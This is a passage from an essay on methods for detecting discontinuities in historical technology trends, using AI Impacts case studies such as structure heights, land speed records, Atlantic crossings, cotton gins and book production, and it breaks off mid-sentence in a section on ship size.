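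Bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies the data sent per second by the distance it can travel, can be calculated without choosing a particular ocean or message length. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in this metric between 1840 and 2015. The arrival of optical fiber shows why the trend is so smooth. The best coaxial cable system of 1975 carried 274 megabits per second and needed equipment to boost the signal about every kilometer. The first commercial fiber system carried only 45 megabits per second but could go up to 10 kilometers between boosters. Because the data rate fell about sixfold while the distance rose about tenfold, the product rose by a factor of only about 1.6, or roughly five years of progress at the 11 percent a year that AI Impacts gives for the period.

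This result depends on assuming that the logarithm of the metric grows exponentially. On an ordinary exponential trend, fiber would be a discontinuity of 27 years, though that larger figure may partly reflect missing intermediate systems. AI Impacts also warns that its analysis contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks probably don't affect the conclusion.

The smooth trend in bandwidth-distance product doesn't show that the telegraph jump was an illusion, either, because the metric ignores how long a message takes to arrive. It measures how much data a system can carry and how far, so a ship full of mail would score well. A merchant in 1858 who wanted to learn the price of cotton in New York that same day would have cared far more about delay than about capacity.

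### The Paris Gun

The Paris Gun's 1918 altitude record shows how much a builder may sacrifice to improve one feature. According to a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020), the gun could fire a 106-kilogram shell about 130 kilometers. This was a small payload for such an enormous gun. Crews had to replace the barrel frequently, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The German army accepted these drawbacks because it wanted to damage morale in Paris, which was a large enough target. The altitude series records the extra height but not the losses in payload, accuracy and barrel life.

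Designers can make such a trade without a new weapon. For a given launch speed, and ignoring air resistance, a projectile fired straight up rises twice as high as one fired at 45 degrees. In the same altitude series, a German V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometers in 1942 and another reached about 175 kilometers in 1944, a discontinuity of 11 years. The 1944 rocket appears to have been launched vertically, so a steeper angle, which sacrificed almost all the rocket's range, could explain much of the gain.

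In the Atlantic example, aircraft improved in both speed and range, and the jump came from a rule about which vehicles qualified. When a jump comes from a trade-off, the technology may not have improved at all. A researcher has to measure several properties together to tell whether it did.

### Putting several properties on one scale

The simplest way to combine two properties into one metric is to multiply them, as in bandwidth-distance product. Rosenberg and Thompson's *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* expresses an airliner's productivity as its speed times its passenger capacity. Multiplication treats a doubling of either property as equally valuable, which may not match what users want.

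A weighted sum makes that choice explicit. *A proposed convention for measuring the state of the art of products or processes* divides each property by a reference value, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the terms. Five imaginary aircraft show how this works:

| Model | Year | Speed (knots) | Range (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Middle | 0 | 150 | 300 |
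| Fast | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Improved | 5 | 180 | 360 |
| Racer | 6 | 400 | 100 |

If the Middle aircraft is the reference and each property has a weight of one half, all three aircraft from year 0 score exactly 1. The Improved model scores 1.2 but sets no record for speed or range, so a researcher who followed only those two records would see no progress in year 5. The Racer doubles the speed record but scores 1.5, only 25 percent more than the Improved model.

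### Surfaces fitted to data

Instead of choosing the weights, researchers can estimate them from past products. Alexander and Nelson (1972), in *Measuring Technological Change*, did this for 47 American aircraft turbine engines. At any given time, engineers can build engines with various combinations of thrust, weight and other properties, but they can't improve one without giving up some of another. These combinations form a trade-off surface. Progress moves the surface outward, and Alexander and Nelson used regression to estimate which properties belonged to which date. Their preferred equation is

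Date = −1187.5 + 156 ln(temperature) + 18.8 ln(thrust) − 26.5 ln(weight) − 20.6 ln(fuel use) + 11.7 ln(pressure) + 13.0 if the engine drives a propeller or shaft

The date is counted in quarters of a year from late 1942. Temperature is that of the gas entering the turbine, fuel use is per unit of thrust, and pressure is the maximum air pressure from forward flight that the engine can withstand. With everything else equal, doubling thrust makes an engine's expected date about three and a quarter years later, and doubling weight makes it about four and a half years earlier. An engine twice as big, with twice the thrust and weight, therefore has an expected date more than a year earlier. As with Koh and Magee's ratios, size alone does not count as progress.

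To see whether an engine was ahead of its time, the researcher compares the date from the equation with the date the engine passed its qualification test. If the equation gives 1965 for an engine that passed in 1960, the engine was five years early. This is close to AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity, except that it considers several properties at once. The equation explains about 90 percent of the variation in dates, and its typical error is 9.6 quarters, or 2.4 years. That error is too large for fine distinctions between engines, but a jump of ten years should still be visible.

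The method assumes that a short list of properties describes every engine, that the surface keeps the same shape, and that it moves smoothly. Alexander and Nelson tested the last two assumptions by splitting their sample. They found little difference between earlier and later engines, with weak evidence of faster progress in the most recent third.

But the equation uses all the engines, including later ones. If a breakthrough improved every engine after a certain year, the regression's weights could shift to fit them, and the first of these engines would look less exceptional than it did at the time. AI Impacts avoids this problem by comparing each new value only with earlier data.

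The weights also reflect what a particular group of engineers tried to improve. When Alexander and Nelson fitted the same equation to 28 Soviet engines, the weight on temperature was 273 instead of 156. A 10 percent rise in temperature would count as about six and a half years of progress on the Soviet scale and less than four on the American one. Both scales still showed an early Soviet lead that ended in the early 1950s, but they would agree less well on a single engine that ran unusually hot.

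The equation gives zero weight to any property it omits, so it would not register a jump in reliability or cost. Alexander, who had helped develop the method, later estimated such equations with Mitchell for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (1984). They concluded that researchers can't rely on product characteristics to measure technological change adequately, because the equations leave out important variables.

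*Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Lim and Anderson, 2016) describes the curved surface that Dodson proposed in 1985 as an ellipsoid. With two properties the surface becomes an ellipse, so each extra knot of speed reduces range by more as an aircraft approaches its maximum speed. But the researcher chooses this shape in advance. An ellipse through the Long-range and Fast aircraft in the table implies that designers in year 0 could have built one with a speed of 158 knots and a range of 316 miles, although nobody did. The Improved model is 20 percent better than the real Middle aircraft but only 14 percent better than this hypothetical one, so the assumed curve hides almost a third of the gain.

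### Letting each product choose its weights

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) compares products without assuming a fixed shape or a single set of weights. It scores each product using the weights most favorable to it, then compares that score with the highest score among the other products at the same weights. At its most favorable weights, two points per knot and one point per mile, the Improved aircraft scores 720. Each aircraft from year 0 scores 600, so the Improved aircraft is 20 percent better than anything available before.

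Technology forecasting with DEA turns such comparisons into a rate of progress by calculating how fast newer products overtook those that were among the best when they came out. The Improved model overtook the Middle one by a factor of 1.2 in five years, which is a rate of 1.2^(1/5) − 1, or about 3.7 percent a year. A forecaster can use this rate to estimate when a future aircraft with specified properties should appear.

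In *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) applied DEA to fighters introduced between 1944 and 1960 to predict when those introduced from 1960 to 1982 would first fly. DEA gave better predictions than an earlier regression model. This is good evidence that the method can follow a trend in several properties, but it does not directly test whether the method can recognize a jump.

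Freedom to choose the weights is a problem because it can make the same aircraft a moderate discontinuity, a small advance or a step backward. The weights most favorable to the Racer count only speed and ignore its poor range, which makes it twice as good as the Fast aircraft. At 3.7 percent a year, that equals 19 years of progress in the six years since the Fast model, a discontinuity of 13 years. With two points per knot and one per mile, the Racer is 25 percent better than the Improved model and only about five years early. With one point per knot and one per mile, it is 7 percent worse than the Improved model.

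Lim and Anderson found a real example among flat-panel displays. When the weights could vary freely from display to display, Sony's XEL-1, an 11-inch panel with low resolution but an extremely high contrast ratio, scored highest. They therefore restricted the weights to represent first home users, who care about size and resolution, and then technical artists, who care more about contrast and response time. OLED displays, which include the XEL-1, improved by an estimated 4.7 percent a year with free weights, 1.1 percent with weights for home users and 12.6 percent with weights for technical artists.

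These differences would greatly affect the size of any discontinuity. A sudden doubling of the overall score would equal about 15 years of progress with free weights, 63 years for home users and less than 6 years for technical artists, which is below the ten-year threshold.

Weights can also come from prices. Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Technological change in U.S. jet fighter aircraft*, estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the price of a fighter. The researcher then doesn't have to choose the weights, but the method works only as well as prices reflect the value of each characteristic.

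### When a combined measure hides a real jump

All of these methods let an advantage in one property make up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable for the Paris Gun, because an army could choose between a longer range and a heavier shell. It can mislead when a user needs a minimum amount of one property. If a customer never flies more than 80 miles, the Racer's speed is a breakthrough, and a measure that penalizes its short range will hide it.

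The 1919 flight would probably look like an ordinary step on a scale that combined aircraft speed and range, since both had been improving for years. Such a scale would describe aviation fairly well but miss the sudden change in travel across the Atlantic. An airplane with a range of 1,500 miles would score only slightly lower than one with a range of 1,600, even though the first would run out of fuel before completing the crossing. A researcher who wants to describe both the technology and its use should therefore report the jump in crossing speed alongside the separate trends in aircraft speed and range.

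## Rules for what counts as a record

Aircraft could not hold the Atlantic speed record before 1919 because only vehicles able to cross the ocean qualified. Every record series has such admission rules, even if they are unwritten. They determine which objects qualify, what the researcher measures on each one, whose confirmation counts, and whether a record stays in the series after the structure that set it collapses. A different rule can change the new record, the previous record, and the past rate of progress, all of which affect the size of a discontinuity.

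### Four lists of tall structures

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* applies four sets of rules to much the same history:

- all structures on land, including masts that need guy wires (cables anchored to the ground) to stay up
- freestanding structures, which have no such support
- freestanding structures still standing at the time
- buildings, which people live or work in

The list of standing structures drops a record-holder when it falls, while all the others keep all-time records. The table gives the size, in years, of every discontinuity of more than ten years. A dash means the structure produced none, often because it did not qualify or did not set a record.

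| Structure | Year | All structures | Freestanding | Still standing | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | ~9,000 | ~9,000 | ~9,000 | – |
| Meidum Pyramid | 2610 BC | ~1,000 | ~1,000 | ~1,000 | – |
| Beauvais Cathedral | 1569 | – | – | 138 | – |
| St. Nikolai, Hamburg | 1874 | – | – | 224 | – |
| Rouen Cathedral | 1876 | – | – | 307 | – |
| Washington Monument | 1884 | 106 | 106 | – | – |
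| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | ~10,000 | ~10,000 | 54 | – |
| Singer Building | 1908 | – | – | – | 383 |
| Metropolitan Life Tower | 1909 | – | – | – | 320 |
| Empire State Building | 1931 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| KVLY-TV mast | 1963 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Taipei 101 | 2004 | – | – | – | 13 |
| Burj Khalifa | 2009–10 | – | 32 | 35 | 90 |

Of these thirteen structures, only the Empire State Building is a discontinuity on all four lists.

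The Eiffel Tower's discontinuity shrinks from about 10,000 years to 54 if the record covers only structures standing at the time, rather than all structures ever built. The tower rose about 131 meters above the Washington Monument, which held both records, so only the earlier rate of progress differs. The all-time record had barely moved since the Middle Ages, and a discontinuity of 10,000 years implies a pace of about 1.3 centimeters a year. Among standing structures, builders had set four records in ten years, from St. Nikolai at 147 meters to the Monument at 169, an average of 2.2 meters a year. At that rate, 131 meters would take 59 years, and subtracting the five years since the Monument leaves 54.

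Those quick records were possible because taller towers had fallen. Lincoln Cathedral's spire, about 160 meters high, came down in a storm in 1548. Lightning later burned the 151-meter spire of St. Mary's in Stralsund, which left Strasbourg Cathedral as the tallest structure at 142 meters. St. Nikolai beat Strasbourg by five meters, a discontinuity of 224 years, but was less than a meter taller than the Great Pyramid originally was. Beauvais and Rouen were also large discontinuities, though both were shorter than Lincoln's spire had been.

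The same cathedrals make the Washington Monument look ordinary. On the all-time lists, the previous record holder was Lincoln Cathedral. Among standing structures, it was Cologne Cathedral, which was completed four years before the Monument and was 12 meters shorter. At the average pace from 1874 to 1880, 12 meters is about seven years of progress, so the Monument was only about three years early.

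### Achievements that did not last

All-time records are usually a better measure of what people can build than records limited to structures still standing. When a 646-meter radio mast in Poland collapsed in 1991, the record for standing structures fell to 629 meters, the height of a mast in North Dakota, but engineers still knew how to build a 646-meter mast.

An all-time record is a less certain guide to what people can still build when nobody repeats the achievement for centuries. Nobody built higher than Lincoln Cathedral until 1884. Builders may have lost the skill, or towns may have lacked the money or the desire, and we can't tell which from a list of heights. Stralsund gave its church a dome instead of a new spire, and Beauvais never rebuilt its cathedral to its full height, but either town could have had reasons other than lost skill. If the skill did disappear, the all-time list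 overstates what people could build in 1700 and omits the progress of those who later recovered it.

However, the list of standing structures would not measure that loss well, because storms and fires determined when its record dropped. Building accounts or failed attempts at repair would be better evidence. Without such evidence, a researcher could keep the all-time record as the main series and use the standing record to check how much the answer depends on this choice.

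It is also unclear whether a structure that fails soon after completion should count as a record. The Meidum Pyramid collapsed because it was poorly designed, and the spire at Beauvais lasted four years. Their builders arguably showed that they could reach a height but not that they could build a stable structure that tall. A rule requiring a structure to stand for ten years would exclude Beauvais and probably Meidum. Without Meidum, the jump would instead occur at the Bent Pyramid, which was even taller and came about ten years later.

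### Which structures qualify

Masts with guy wires were the tallest structures on land from 1954 to 2008. If they count, the KVLY-TV mast is a 20-year discontinuity and the Burj Khalifa is not one, because the previous record was a 646-meter mast in Poland. If they don't count, the previous record was the 553-meter CN Tower in Toronto, and the Burj Khalifa is a 32-year discontinuity.

The Burj Khalifa would hold no record if oil platforms were counted and measured from the sea floor, because some have been longer than any structure on land since about 1980. Guinness World Records apparently counted the Petronius oil platform, which rises 610 meters from the sea floor, as freestanding, but AI Impacts ignores height under water.

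The discontinuities found for early skyscrapers depend heavily on whether churches count as buildings. AI Impacts took its heights from a list that includes churches, so in its data the Singer Building follows centuries of very slow growth in the height of church spires. The Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat, which awards the title of world's tallest building, requires that people can occupy at least half of a building's height. A church with a long spire would probably fail this test.

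If churches don't count, the record might run from the New York World Building, 94 meters tall in 1890, to the Manhattan Life Insurance Building, 106 meters tall in 1894. At that rate of three meters a year, builders would have reached the Singer Building's 187 meters in about 1921, making it 13 years early instead of 383 with churches included. Even this jump would disappear if Philadelphia City Hall, an earlier tower of more than 150 meters, also counted.

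### Where to stop measuring

Height to tip runs from the lowest significant open-air entrance for pedestrians to the highest point of any kind. Architectural height starts at the same place and includes spires, but not antennas, signs or flagpoles. AI Impacts uses height to tip for its three lists of structures and architectural height for buildings. The building list differs from the others in both what it includes and how it measures height, so a reader can't attribute the Burj Khalifa's rise from 32 years to 90 to either difference alone.

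Taipei 101 counts as a 13-year discontinuity in building height only because antennas are excluded. The antennas on Chicago's Sears Tower reached 527 meters by 2000, while Taipei 101 reached about 509, so Taipei 101 would not have set a record if buildings were measured to the tip.

Spires count toward a building's official height because a committee decided that they should. In April 1996, according to the website Vertical Urbanism, the CTBUH's height committee counted the spires of the Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur, which made them the world's tallest buildings. Their official height is 452 meters, against 442 for the Sears Tower, although their roofs are about 63 meters lower than its roof. Many people objected, especially in Chicago, and the CTBUH added categories for the highest occupied floor, the roof and the tip of the antenna.

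Someone still has to apply a written definition. Illinois Institute of Technology's *CTBUH Affirms One World Trade Center Height* explains that removing the cladding around the mast of One World Trade Center in New York, which was planned to be 1,776 feet tall, made it unclear whether the mast was a spire or an antenna. The Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat (CTBUH) ruled in favor of the full height. Revising a definition can also change heights already recorded. Building Design+Construction's *CTBUH changes height criteria; Burj Dubai height increases, others decrease* reports that one revision raised the official height of Burj Dubai (now Burj Khalifa) and lowered those of other buildings.

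Builders design for the rules that determine which building counts as the tallest. The owners of the Chrysler Building secretly assembled a 38-meter spire inside it to overtake 40 Wall Street, which had the higher usable floor. The Burj Khalifa's highest usable floor is at 585 meters, and the remaining 244 meters or so are for show. Height to tip is a reasonable measure of how high engineers can build, and the highest usable floor is a better measure of how high people can live and work. Architectural height is less suited to either purpose because it counts a mast only if it is part of the design, a distinction that has little to do with engineering or use.

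### A jet car without driven wheels

In August 1963 Craig Breedlove drove the jet-powered Spirit of America across the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah at an average of 407 miles per hour. The official car record was 394, set by John Cobb in 1947. According to Arron's *Golden era of the land speed record*, the FIA, the governing body for car racing, required a car to have four wheels, with at least two driven by the engine. Spirit of America did not qualify because it had three wheels and was pushed by its jet's thrust.

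The FIM, which governs motorcycle racing, kept its records for vehicles with one driving wheel. The Classic MotorCycle's *The way we were* reports that the FIM created a special category for jet-powered three-wheelers and then hesitated over Breedlove's figures.

In July 1964 Donald Campbell set the official car record of 403 miles per hour in Bluebird. Breedlove had already gone faster, but in a car whose engine, unlike Bluebird's, did not drive its wheels. Jet cars raised the top speed to 537 that October. On December 11, 1964, the two governing bodies agreed to recognize the highest speed of any wheeled vehicle, whether or not its engine drove the wheels. Art Arfons's jet car Green Monster belatedly became the absolute record-holder, according to *Land Speed Racing Records*, while Bluebird kept a separate record for wheel-driven cars.

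The old rule kept jets out of the official car record for sixteen months, so the record went straight from 403 to 537 miles per hour in December, less than five months after Campbell's run. AI Impacts puts the pace before the jet cars' rapid gains at 1.8 miles per hour a year, which makes that change equal to about 74 years of progress. But if each run counts from the day it took place, the speeds are 407, 413, 434, 469, 526 and 537. With the history divided into several linear trends, AI Impacts then finds jumps of only 12 and 13 years among the early jet cars, and no discontinuity at the first jet run.

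Permanently excluding cars that aren't driven through their wheels would have hidden the change. The fastest wheel-driven car reached 463 miles per hour in 2018, only 60 miles per hour faster than Bluebird 54 years earlier. That series is useful to engineers studying how cars put power through their wheels. As a measure of how fast a person could travel on land, Breedlove's run counts from August 1963, because his car reached that speed before the later agreement.

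Certification is still useful because officials average two runs in opposite directions, which cancels out the effect of the wind. Cobb reached 403 miles per hour on a single run in 1947, but his official two-run average was 9 miles per hour lower. The two-way rule dates from 1914, when a car took the record at 124 miles per hour even though a steam car had reached 128 in 1906. A researcher who joined the official entries into one series would find that the record fell between those years. Today's rules also require a new record to beat the old one by at least 1 percent. At 400 miles per hour, that is more than two years of progress at the pace before jet cars, so a few small gains could build up before any of them counted.

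### Debris, birds and pellets in space

No governing body oversees records for the highest altitude that any object has reached, so the AI Impacts researchers had to set their own rules. They counted anything that people sent up with technology, even by accident, including thrown rocks and debris from gunpowder explosions. They excluded objects tied to birds and debris carried up by hurricanes. They measured altitude from the ground at the launch site, which excludes mountain climbers and people who glided down from towers.

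Whether accidents count as records can affect which balloon flight is the first large discontinuity. The researchers estimate that an explosion in 1280 threw debris about 2.5 kilometers high. The first hydrogen balloon flight, in December 1783, went only slightly higher, to 2.7 kilometers. The researchers report the first large discontinuity, of 1,032 years, for a balloon that reached four kilometers in 1784. Without the debris, the 1783 balloons might have been the first instead. But the researchers think early kites could have reached one or two kilometers, so excluding accidents might not change much.

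Researchers who measure records in space travel must decide when an achievement happened. In October 1957, a rocket and explosive charges sent at least one centimeter-sized pellet into orbit around the Sun. AI Impacts estimates that it was 864,000 kilometers away after a day and took about a year and a half to reach the other side of the Sun. The discontinuity is 35 years if researchers count the first day's distance as the record and enter later distances as the pellet reached them, but 66 years if they assign the whole eventual distance to the day after launch.

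Strictly speaking, an altitude record never jumps, because a rising object passes through every altitude below its highest point. A researcher can record the distance reached after a fixed short period to see how much can change in that time, or credit the final distance to the date of the invention to see how much that single invention contributed.

### Passengers who could have crossed

AI Impacts' series for passengers crossing the Atlantic includes any vehicle that could very probably have carried a person across alive, even if nobody was aboard. This makes sense for a measure of capability, because a vehicle's speed does not depend on whether it carried anyone. Every record AI Impacts found involved a passenger, so requiring one would have given the same results.

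The requirement that the passenger survive matters more, because it excludes the R-7 missile of 1957. Without the missile, Concorde in 1973 and the SR-71 spy plane in 1974 count as discontinuities of 19 and 21 years. Neither sets a record in the series for military payloads, because the missile was far faster. Similarly, the 1919 flight sets no record for messages, because the telegraph cable of 1858 was faster.

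Some cases are open to interpretation. Astronauts in low orbit cross the Atlantic at about 15,000 knots, and people first went into orbit in 1961, twelve years before Concorde's record. AI Impacts evidently does not count this as delivery across the ocean. If it did, neither Concorde nor the SR-71 would have set a record.

The rules also change partway through the series. AI Impacts bases its records for 1841 to 1909 on the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service, but the 1919 record was a single flight in a modified bomber. If aircraft had also needed to be in regular service, they would have entered the series later, and the size of the jump would have depended on their speed by then.

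### Stating the rules in advance

A researcher who settles these questions after seeing the data may choose, even without meaning to, the rule that creates or removes a jump. It is safer to write down the following before collecting any values:

- **Purpose:** the capability that the series should represent, such as how high people can build or how high they can live.
- **Eligible objects:** a definition, plus decisions on likely boundary cases, such as churches, masts with guy wires and jet cars.
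- **Measurement:** where it starts and stops, which attachments count, and whether the value comes from one attempt or an average.
- **Demonstration:** whether someone must have done the thing, or whether it is enough that they could have, and how probable success must be.
- **Proof:** which certifiers or sources count, and what happens to achievements that they rejected for reasons unrelated to performance.
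- **Date:** whether an entry belongs to the day of the achievement, its completion or its official recognition, and how to date one that continues for years.
- **Lost achievements:** whether they stay in the series, how long they must have lasted, and what evidence would show that people had lost the skill.
- **Changes in the rules:** whether to apply one rule to the whole history or start a new series at each change.
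- **Alternatives:** at least one other reasonable set of rules, with a commitment to report its results too.

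## Missing records, uncertain dates and unreliable claims

Even with clear rules about which achievements to include, a researcher won't find every one that qualifies. Some left no written trace, and others can be dated only roughly or are known only from a boast. How much a gap matters depends mostly on where it falls in the series.

### How a gap creates a jump

Suppose this is the complete record of an imaginary technology, with the earlier rate calculated each time from 1900 to the previous entry:

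| Year | Value | Earlier rate (units a year) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 100 | – | – |
| 1910 | 110 | – | – |
| 1912 | 130 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 1914 | 150 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 1916 | 170 | 3.6 | 4 |

Progress sped up after 1910, so the 1912 entry is 18 years ahead of the earlier trend. The next two entries are less surprising because the trend by then includes the faster pace.

Now suppose nobody finds the entries for 1912 and 1914. The series then goes from 110 in 1910 to 170 in 1916. At one unit a year, the gain of 60 units equals 60 years of progress but took only six, so D is 54. The gap merges three steps into one and hides the evidence that the pace had already risen.

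At a fixed rate of progress, n missing records divide a discontinuity of D years into n + 1 parts that add up to D, so at least one part is D/(n + 1) years or more. Breaking a 400-year discontinuity into steps of at most ten years would therefore take at least 39 missing records. Fewer may be enough in practice, because each early gain also raises the rate for later entries.

Gaps in the data during steady progress do little harm. If the imaginary technology reached 103 in 1903 and 107 in 1907, adding those values to the table would not change the rate, which depends only on the first and last entries. Records also never fall, so a record missing between two known dates must have a value within the range of the two known records. If the record was 200 in 1920 and 205 in 1950, no missing jump in between can exceed five units.

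AI Impacts considers knowing the trend just before an apparent jump more important than filling a gap in which little total progress occurred. When its researchers gathered their own data, they searched until they had most of what was readily available or had thoroughly covered the periods that mattered.

Searching hardest around apparent jumps is an efficient way to remove false ones, but it won't find jumps hidden by missing records. Suppose the imaginary technology had instead jumped from 110 in 1910 to 130 in 1911, then stalled until it reached 131 in 1931. The 1911 record would be 19 years ahead of trend. A researcher who missed it would see a gain of 21 units in 21 years, exactly on trend, and would have no reason to search further. This method therefore tends to make the final count of jumps too low.

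### Rules for uncertain data

When an entry's value is uncertain, AI Impacts uses the low end of the range. This makes that entry look less like a jump but the next one look more like one. For example, suppose a metric was 5 in 1899, somewhere from 10 to 12 in 1909, and 20 in 1914. If the 1909 value is 10, the 1914 entry comes 15 years earlier than it would have at the 1899–1909 rate. If the 1909 value is 12, the earlier rate is higher and the remaining gain is smaller, so the 1914 entry is only about 6 years early. AI Impacts may note the higher value if it is likely and affects the next point.

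The rule for dates has a similar effect. If progress happened at some time between 2010 and 2015, the researchers date it to 2015. That allows more time for the progress but less time before the next entry. Suppose a metric was 100 in 2000, reached 110 sometime between 2010 and 2015, and was 130 in 2018. Dating the middle entry to 2015 puts the 2018 entry 27 years ahead of the earlier trend, while dating it to 2010 puts the 2018 entry only 12 years ahead.

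So neither rule gives conservative estimates across a whole series. To find the smallest plausible size for a particular jump, a researcher should use the new entry's lowest value and latest date, and the previous record's highest value and earliest date.

AI Impacts also uses some entries to establish the trend without testing them for discontinuities. Apart from entries with fewer than two predecessors, these are mostly entries whose value is ambiguous or for which the researchers expect earlier data to be missing. This rule removes many false jumps, but it can also remove real ones, especially from the first years of a technology. An untested leap also raises the past rate of progress that later entries are compared with, which makes them look less sudden.

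Two earlier entries are a very low minimum for establishing a trend. For example, Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, counts as a discontinuity of 1,465 years in Atlantic crossing speed. The trend before it is based on one speed from around the year 1000 and another from Columbus's first crossing, even though crossing times vary between voyages.

Indirect evidence is sometimes more reliable than any surviving direct measurement. The German army dismantled its Paris Guns and never handed one over, so nobody else could test how high they fired. Grace (2020) argues in *Discontinuous progress in history* that this probably doesn't affect the altitude record. Observers knew that shells fired from about 70 miles away had landed in Paris, and a shell's height is closely related to its range.

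### Slave voyages and ocean liners

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* relies on very different sources for different centuries. Between Columbus and 1841, the fastest crossings the researchers know of come from a database of more than 36,000 voyages by slave ships. They combined voyage times with the distances between ports for the trips that might have been fastest. Only three voyages set records, and all three were far faster than the others.

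A database this large is likely to contain some false speed records even if it is very accurate. If one entry in 10,000 had a wrong date that made the voyage look much too short, there would be three or four such entries, and they would probably appear among the fastest voyages. A false record can also hide real ones, because later ships don't enter the series until they beat it.

AI Impacts suggests that the three voyages may be errors or may have involved unusual ships or circumstances. If the ships were unusual, others that weren't carrying slaves probably made faster trips, so these voyages wouldn't be jumps in the speed of ships generally. AI Impacts therefore does not look for discontinuities in this period.

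They do use the voyages to estimate the longer trend, but replacing the three outliers with slower, more credible voyages does not seem to affect whether later discontinuities exist. The choice makes no difference for the 1919 flight, because its earlier rate comes entirely from liners between 1841 and 1909.

The data for those liners are much better. Shipping companies wanted the Blue Riband, and the series has 56 entries in 68 years, or about one every 15 months. IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* gives crossing times of fifteen and a half days in 1838, just under nine in 1848, barely over six in 1888 and just under five in 1908. The only discontinuity in this period, from the steamship Oregon in 1884, was equal to about ten years of progress. Gaps in the liner records are unlikely to hide a large jump, though some other type of vessel could have been faster.

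### The gap before Concorde

Concorde's 1973 crossing record counts as a discontinuity of 19 years, but the researchers found no records from the 15 years before it. This is the worst place for a gap, because missing records could make Concorde's jump look larger than it was. To limit that possibility, the researchers used a 1979 airliner flight that set the record for the fastest subsonic crossing and was much slower than Concorde. No earlier subsonic flight can have been faster than the 1979 one, so missing subsonic flights can't explain all of Concorde's lead.

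The 1979 aircraft dated from 1965. AI Impacts estimates that if someone had flown equally fast in 1965, Concorde would still be a discontinuity of around 20 years. Such a flight would have reduced both Concorde's gain in speed over the previous record and the time since that record. The known record was 486 knots in 1958 and had been rising by about 16 knots a year, so the trend would have reached about 590 knots by 1965. A 1965 flight at that speed would leave Concorde's discontinuity unchanged, and a slower one would slightly increase it.

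The argument that Concorde was a discontinuity assumes that no other supersonic aircraft had crossed the Atlantic before it. AI Impacts found no earlier crossing but could not rule one out. But a US Air Force B-58 bomber flew from New York to Paris in May 1961 in about three hours and twenty minutes, at roughly 945 knots. If that flight counts, it was about 25 years ahead of the trend, and the discontinuity belongs to the B-58, twelve years earlier, instead of Concorde.

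### Whitney's gin and its predecessors

AI Impacts had to decide which claims about cotton gins to believe. Whitney estimated that two workers using his gin could match a hundred workers using foot-powered gins, which comes to 1,250 pounds per person per day. Estimates for slightly later gins are below 400 pounds. AI Impacts treats Whitney's figure as an exaggeration and measures discontinuities using only claims it classifies as credible, though it acknowledges that some of its classifications may well be wrong.

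The credible records before and after Whitney's invention are 32.5 pounds for a foot gin in 1747, 125 pounds for Joseph Eve's gin in 1788 and 333 pounds for an improved version of Whitney's gin in 1795. From 1747 to 1788, output grew by about 3.3 percent a year. The improved gin reached its output 23 years earlier than that growth rate would predict. If Whitney's own figure for his original gin were correct, that gin would have been about 65 years early.

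No credible figure exists for the performance of the original 1793 cotton gin, because other people copied and improved it almost immediately. If it was as good as the 1795 version, it was 25 years ahead of the earlier trend. If it accounted for only half the progress from Eve's gin to the 1795 version, it was 13 years ahead, and the 1795 version was no more than ten years ahead. AI Impacts therefore gives a range of 10 to 25 years.

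At a fixed rate of progress, the discontinuities for Eve's and Whitney's cotton gins must add up to about 23 years, so at least one must exceed 11 years. The missing figure for 1793 affects which gin the moderate discontinuity is attributed to, but it can't remove that discontinuity. An unknown gin built between Eve's and Whitney's could remove it.

The much larger jumps of 1747 and 1788 are less believable. Before the foot gin, the documented rate of progress was about 0.05 percent a year. At that rate, a 65 percent improvement would take a thousand years, so any gin moderately better than the last documented one looks like an enormous leap. The dates are also uncertain, because each entry has the date of the claim, and the gin it describes may be older.

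Searching further for earlier gins may not help much. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a conference poster abstract, notes that very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself.

Whitney's cotton gin counts as a modest advance only because accounts of obscure earlier machines survive. If no account of Eve's gin had survived, the previous record would be the foot gin of 1747, and Whitney's gin would look like a leap of several thousand years of progress.

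### Book production by the century

A series can also have large gaps by design. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates of the number of books Western Europe produced in the previous hundred years, with one estimate per century until 1500 and one every fifty years after that. The series has discontinuities of 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550.

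With values this far apart, a large discontinuity does not require a sudden change. Suppose growth speeds up to k times its earlier rate and stays there. After n years, the metric has made kn years of progress, so

D = (k − 1) × n

A researcher with one value per century will find a first discontinuity a hundred times as large as the one a researcher with annual values will find in the same history.

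The estimates are 2.75 million books for 1400 and 17.6 million for 1500. Steady growth at 2.8 times the earlier rate would account for the whole increase and produce the 180-year discontinuity, but an annual series would be only 1.8 years ahead of trend after the first year.

Gutenberg's printing press, invented around 1439, may have caused a sudden rise in annual book production. Totals for whole centuries can't show whether it did, because the figure for 1500 combines decades of hand-copying with decades of printing. The totals also depend on uncertain estimates by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden. For manuscripts, they started with a sample and applied many corrections for the places and periods it represented poorly. For printed books, they multiplied the number of titles in library catalogs by cautious estimates of print run sizes and made no allowance for lost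 books. AI Impacts considers the printed totals somewhat more reliable, but only as a lower bound.

Book prices clearly fell after printing arrived, but the earlier English data are too sparse to show how far the fall departed from the trend. They include only 32 price quotations from before 1450, and these vary widely, partly because it is hard to adjust for a manuscript's size and quality.

### How warships limit the trend for all ships

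AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* has no long series for the largest ship of any kind, so it compares the Great Eastern of 1858 with the largest Royal Navy ships. This would be misleading if merchant ships had been growing much faster than warships. The researchers rule that out without needing a series for merchant ships:

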